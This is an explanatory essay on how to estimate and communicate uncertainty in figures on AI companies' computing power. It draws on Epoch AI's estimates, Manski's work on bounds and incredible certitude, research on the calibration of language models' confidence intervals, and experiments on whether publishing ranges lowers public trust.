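The published interval matches a correlation of zero between spending and price per chip-hour, but there are reasons to expect a positive or a negative one. The reported cloud spending may include extras such as storage. In that case the total overstates what Anthropic paid for chips, but its effective price per chip-hour was also higher, so the two errors offset each other. If Anthropic instead spent more than the press reported, it may also have earned larger discounts, and both would mean more chips.

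Epoch AI includes correlation elsewhere in its models. It set the correlation between the 2024 and 2025 spending totals at 0.5, presumably because the same journalists reported both and any mistake in definition would affect both. It also used 0.5 for the correlation between DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing and its share of Google's other computing. That calculation adds the two shares, so the correlation makes the interval wider.

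### What an interval leaves out

Intervals usually cover uncertainty about the inputs, such as price and spending, but often leave out uncertainty about what a number means and whether its source is honest.

An estimate can change substantially depending on what it counts. Including the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers could raise the estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 from 1.74 million to nearly 2.2 million H100-equivalents, the top of the published interval. Epoch AI excludes those computers because OpenAI doesn't pay for them. It includes the equivalent computers for Anthropic because Anthropic does pay for them, and they make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

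As Epoch AI counts it, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic. Including partners' computers for both companies raises the ratio to about 1.8, and excluding them for both gives 1.6. The interval for OpenAI doesn't account for the choice of whether to count partners' computers, though it does account for a 10% chance that OpenAI's gigawatts refer to whole facilities instead of computing equipment.

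A biased source is harder to handle because its errors tend to go in one direction. Epoch AI put an interval of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts around the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo about Anthropic. That interval extends by nearly the same factor both ways, which implies that OpenAI was as likely to overstate a competitor's capacity as to understate it.

OpenAI estimated that its own accounting method would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 by 27%, from $30 billion to $22 billion. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances, cited by Axios, said net reporting would reduce it by only 6–10%. Both sources had an interest in the answer, and they may have measured different things. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have subtracted the cost of computing as well as the cloud partners' share. Averaging the two estimates would give a figure that matches neither definition, so it is better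 to report both with their sources and definitions.

Intervals also don't account for mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a category called "Other", which had inflated its world total for chip ownership by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Running more simulations doesn't correct such errors. Epoch AI runs 10,000 simulations for its estimates of memory and packaging, but any error in its chip sales figures affects all of them.

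The economist Charles Manski made a related distinction between transitory, permanent and conceptual uncertainty in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015). Transitory uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, such as when a government revises its first estimate of economic output. Permanent uncertainty remains because the data are incomplete, for example when people don't answer a survey. Conceptual uncertainty concerns what a statistic means. If a revenue figure leaks before a company closes its books, waiting for the accounts will reduce the transitory uncertainty, but not the conceptual uncertainty about whether gross or net revenue is the right measure.

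### Manski's case against unwarranted certainty

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) mainly criticizes researchers for publishing single numbers their evidence can't support. He calls this practice "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that isn't credible. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted in 2017 that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office wrote that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. An economist Manski cites says that, for some tax changes, an honest analyst could report a number half or twice as large as the official one.

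Researchers often say their audience wants one number. When Manski presented early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski answers that people who take an estimate as exact will see no reason to collect better data or spread their risks.

He proposes starting instead with what the data show without further assumptions. Suppose 10% of the businesses surveyed answer, and 25% of those that answer use AI. These users make up 2.5% of all the businesses surveyed. If none of the businesses that didn't answer use AI, the true share is 2.5%, and if all of them do, it is 92.5%.

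An analyst can then add assumptions and show how each one changes the estimate. If businesses that didn't answer use AI at 0.5 to 1.5 times the rate of those that did, the true share is between 14% and 36%. If the rates are equal, the share is 25%, the figure a headline would give. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison, citing Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", the principle that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible.

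Manski argues that a range as wide as 2.5% to 92.5% reflects real gaps in the data, which an assumption nobody can defend doesn't fill. Critics object that such a range is too wide to be informative. He recommends the middle ground, rather than the widest bounds, if analysts know something about the people who didn't answer. In the example, the bounds show that almost all the precision of the 25% figure comes from an assumption about the businesses that didn't respond.

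Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies the argument to theories as well as numbers. He sees no good reason to base a policy on only the simplest of several explanations that fit the data equally well. The same applies to Anthropic's spending between 2024 and 2025, which could have grown early or late in that period and still matched the annual totals.

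### Why decisions may still need probabilities

The usual reply to Manski is that decision-makers need to know how likely the possibilities are. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which describes the European Food Safety Authority's approach, holds that they need information on uncertainty to decide rationally. Even calling a food "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty.

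For example, an electricity company has to choose the size of a grid connection before it knows how much power a new data center will use. A small connection costs $100 million and a large one $160 million. If the company builds the small one and demand turns out to be high, an upgrade will cost another $150 million.

| Choice | Cost if demand is low | Cost if demand is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
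| Small connection | $100 million | $250 million | $90 million |
| Large connection | $160 million | $160 million | $60 million |

Manski discusses two rules for deciding without probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the extra cost compared with the choice that would have been best. Both rules lead to the large connection here.

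Adding a probability can reverse the decision. If high demand has a 10% chance, the small connection costs $115 million on average, $45 million less than the large one. The small connection stays cheaper on average as long as the probability is below 40%. A rough guess is good enough if the company is confident that the true chance is between 5% and 30%. If the evidence allows anything from 20% to 60%, the company should know that its decision depends on which probability it guesses.

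Manski and his critics disagree less than it may seem. He treats decisions based on a person's own probabilities as a standard approach, but objects to probabilities that look more precise than the evidence allows. He criticizes an online tool that gives women an exact risk of breast cancer without a margin of error, although the researchers whose work it uses had calculated such margins and found that they varied widely. A 90% interval based on guessed inputs also looks more precise than the evidence allows. The best solution is to publish the interval and say which inputs are guesses, as Epoch AI does when it calls its 2024 estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's computing "a fairly unprincipled guess".

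Some rules require a single number, such as a revenue figure to compare with California's $500 million threshold. Manski accepts single figures in accounting for this reason, and he praises the US accounting standards board for asking accountants to label estimates as estimates and explain the limits of the method.

### Intervals that are too narrow

People tend to be too confident in the ranges they estimate. Manski's 2018 paper summarizes experiments in which psychologists asked people to give ranges for quantities they didn't know exactly, and the true values fell outside those ranges more often than they should have. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman considered this bias well established in 1974. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that the result is fragile, because people often express more uncertainty when researchers word the questions differently.

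Experts who estimate chip sales can make the same mistake. To estimate what Google paid for its chips, Epoch AI first assumed that Broadcom's profit margin in its 2023 fiscal year was between 65% and 75%. In January 2026, after experts commented, Epoch AI changed this to between 55% and 70%, so the middle of the old range became the top of the new one. For a chip that cost $1,000 to make, the change lowered the estimated price from about $2,900–4,000 to about $2,200–3,300.

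An estimator might ask a language model for a missing input such as a profit margin. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 178 statistics calculated from data on health, salaries and company funding. One was the average funding of non-technology companies outside the United States with more than 10 employees. Published sources are unlikely to contain such specific averages, so the models had to reason from what they knew. They gave each answer as a probability distribution.

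The models' estimates were about as accurate as an average of five random data points. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than such an average in 74% of the health questions, 51% of the funding questions and 37% of the salary questions. It beat an average of 30 data points in 38%, 51% and 9% of those questions, respectively. The funding result barely changed, probably because a few huge funding rounds can distort even an average of 30 companies.

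A model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and changing the prompt or other settings made little difference. The estimates were more useful when combined with real data. For company funding, o4-mini's estimate combined with 30 data points beat the data alone 82% of the time. A forecaster with a few known profit margins could therefore use a model's guess as a starting point, but not as a substitute for those margins.

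Other researchers tested whether models' ranges contain the truth as often as they should:

| Test | What the models gave | Stated confidence | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | Ranges for rough estimation questions | 99% | About 65% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Ranges for 1,000 forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |
| *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, May 2026 | Confidence in a chosen answer | 88% on average | 79% |

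Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small, inexpensive models to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models didn't give wider ranges when asked for higher confidence. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges contained it 64% of the time. The result may not apply to larger models.

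*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger models, which could search news articles from January to August 2025 before forecasting figures for the following months. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained 79.1% of the answers. If its errors were lognormal, a range extending a factor of 1.5 each way would have to be widened to a factor of 1.7 to contain 90%. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Forecasters of tokens, users and revenue should therefore be careful, since many of their figures are in the millions or billions. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and developers have released stronger models since.

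*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models don't adjust their confidence enough to the difficulty of a question. On one of the easier tasks, they reported 80.5% confidence but were right 92% of the time. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's stated confidence would therefore make it less accurate for some answers.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They measured how far the true answers fell outside a model's ranges on practice questions, then used these misses to widen its ranges on new questions. With 500 practice questions, the method widens each 99% range by the fifth-largest miss. The corrected ranges contained the true answer about as often as stated.

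People who estimate AI companies' figures could do the same in principle. The formula needs at least nine past cases for a 90% interval, and with exactly nine, it widens every new interval by the largest past miss. It also assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Companies mostly disclose figures that are easier to estimate, so a correction based on past disclosures would probably leave the intervals for DeepMind's or Meta's computing power too narrow.

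### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Organizations may hesitate to publish ranges because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

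In one online experiment, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across this and two other topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small difference between showing the number alone and adding a range could have been due to chance.

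In the four online experiments combined, people trusted numbers given with a range slightly less than numbers given alone. Trust fell more than three times as much when the uncertainty was stated in words. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source of the numbers. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", trusted the figure about as much as those who saw 3.9% alone.

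The format made a difference in other ways:

- Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people think a number was less certain.
- Giving a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number, while giving both did not. Manski's bounds may therefore be easier to accept alongside a best estimate.
- Doubling the width of a range didn't make people see the number as more uncertain. Readers of an unfamiliar figure probably need to be told whether its range is wide.

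*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not lower trust in its source. Earlier studies gave more mixed results. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, in some of them 25–49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

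Unwarranted certainty can also reduce trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomized trial about vaccines, concludes that confident announcements can help at first but do damage when people see conflicting information.

Most of these experiments concerned official statistics or public health, so readers might react differently to a research group's estimate of a private company's computers. Some loss of trust is also reasonable, because people who learn that a number could be off by a factor of 1.4 should rely on it less than when they thought it was exact.

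### Good practice, by example

A careless report of the estimate worked through earlier might read "Anthropic has 209,000 H100s". A better version is:

> On December 31, 2024, Anthropic was using computing power equal to about 210,000 H100s (90% interval 145,000 to 300,000), according to an estimate that Epoch AI published on September 3, 2026. The estimate divides Anthropic's reported cloud spending by an assumed rental price. It includes the computers that run Claude for cloud partners' customers.

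The as-of date is essential because Anthropic's computing power grew more than fivefold in the following year, by Epoch AI's estimates. The publication date lets readers check whether better evidence has appeared since. Naming the kind of source also matters, because readers can tell from the words "reported spending" that the company hasn't confirmed the figure.

Rounding prevents a false impression of precision. Dividing the rounded inputs gives 209,600, while Epoch AI's model gives 209,000. This difference is meaningless when the interval spans a factor of two. But analysts should round only at the end. Five companies with 4.4 million chips each have 22 million in total, but rounding each to 4 million first gives 20 million. Epoch AI leaves some detailed chip figures unrounded for this reason and warns readers not to treat them as precise.

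A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and shows how much the result moves:

| Change | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Price of $1.51 an hour | 271,000 |
| Price of $2.52 an hour | 162,000 |
| Spending of $2.73 billion a year | 160,000 |
| Spending of $4.47 billion a year | 262,000 |

The two inputs contribute about equally to the uncertainty. Learning the exact price would narrow the interval by only about a third, to roughly 163,000–268,000, so a much better estimate requires better data on both inputs. A test like this also shows readers who disagree with one assumption how much their own value would change the answer.

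Published code lets readers test an estimate with their own assumptions. Epoch AI keeps its chip sales models in a public repository, where anyone can change a price and rerun the calculation. Its documentation for developers' computing power also lists every intermediate result, so readers can find the step where two analysts disagree.

A revision history should keep the old values and include the reason for each change. According to its changelogs, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips because Amazon had disclosed new information, and lowered the ownership total to correct the mistake with Oracle's chips. At the end of April 2026, it expanded the dataset to include Nvidia chips smuggled into China. Only the first two changes are evidence of how accurate the earlier estimates were, and a reader who saw just the new totals couldn't tell them apart from the third.

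Old values can also help estimate future errors. Two regional Federal Reserve Banks keep the government's successive estimates of US economic output. Manski points out that analysts can use the size of past revisions to put a range around the newest estimate, if they believe revisions will keep following the same pattern. AI datasets are too new, and their methods change too often, for this to work well yet. It will work later only if their maintainers keep every value they publish.
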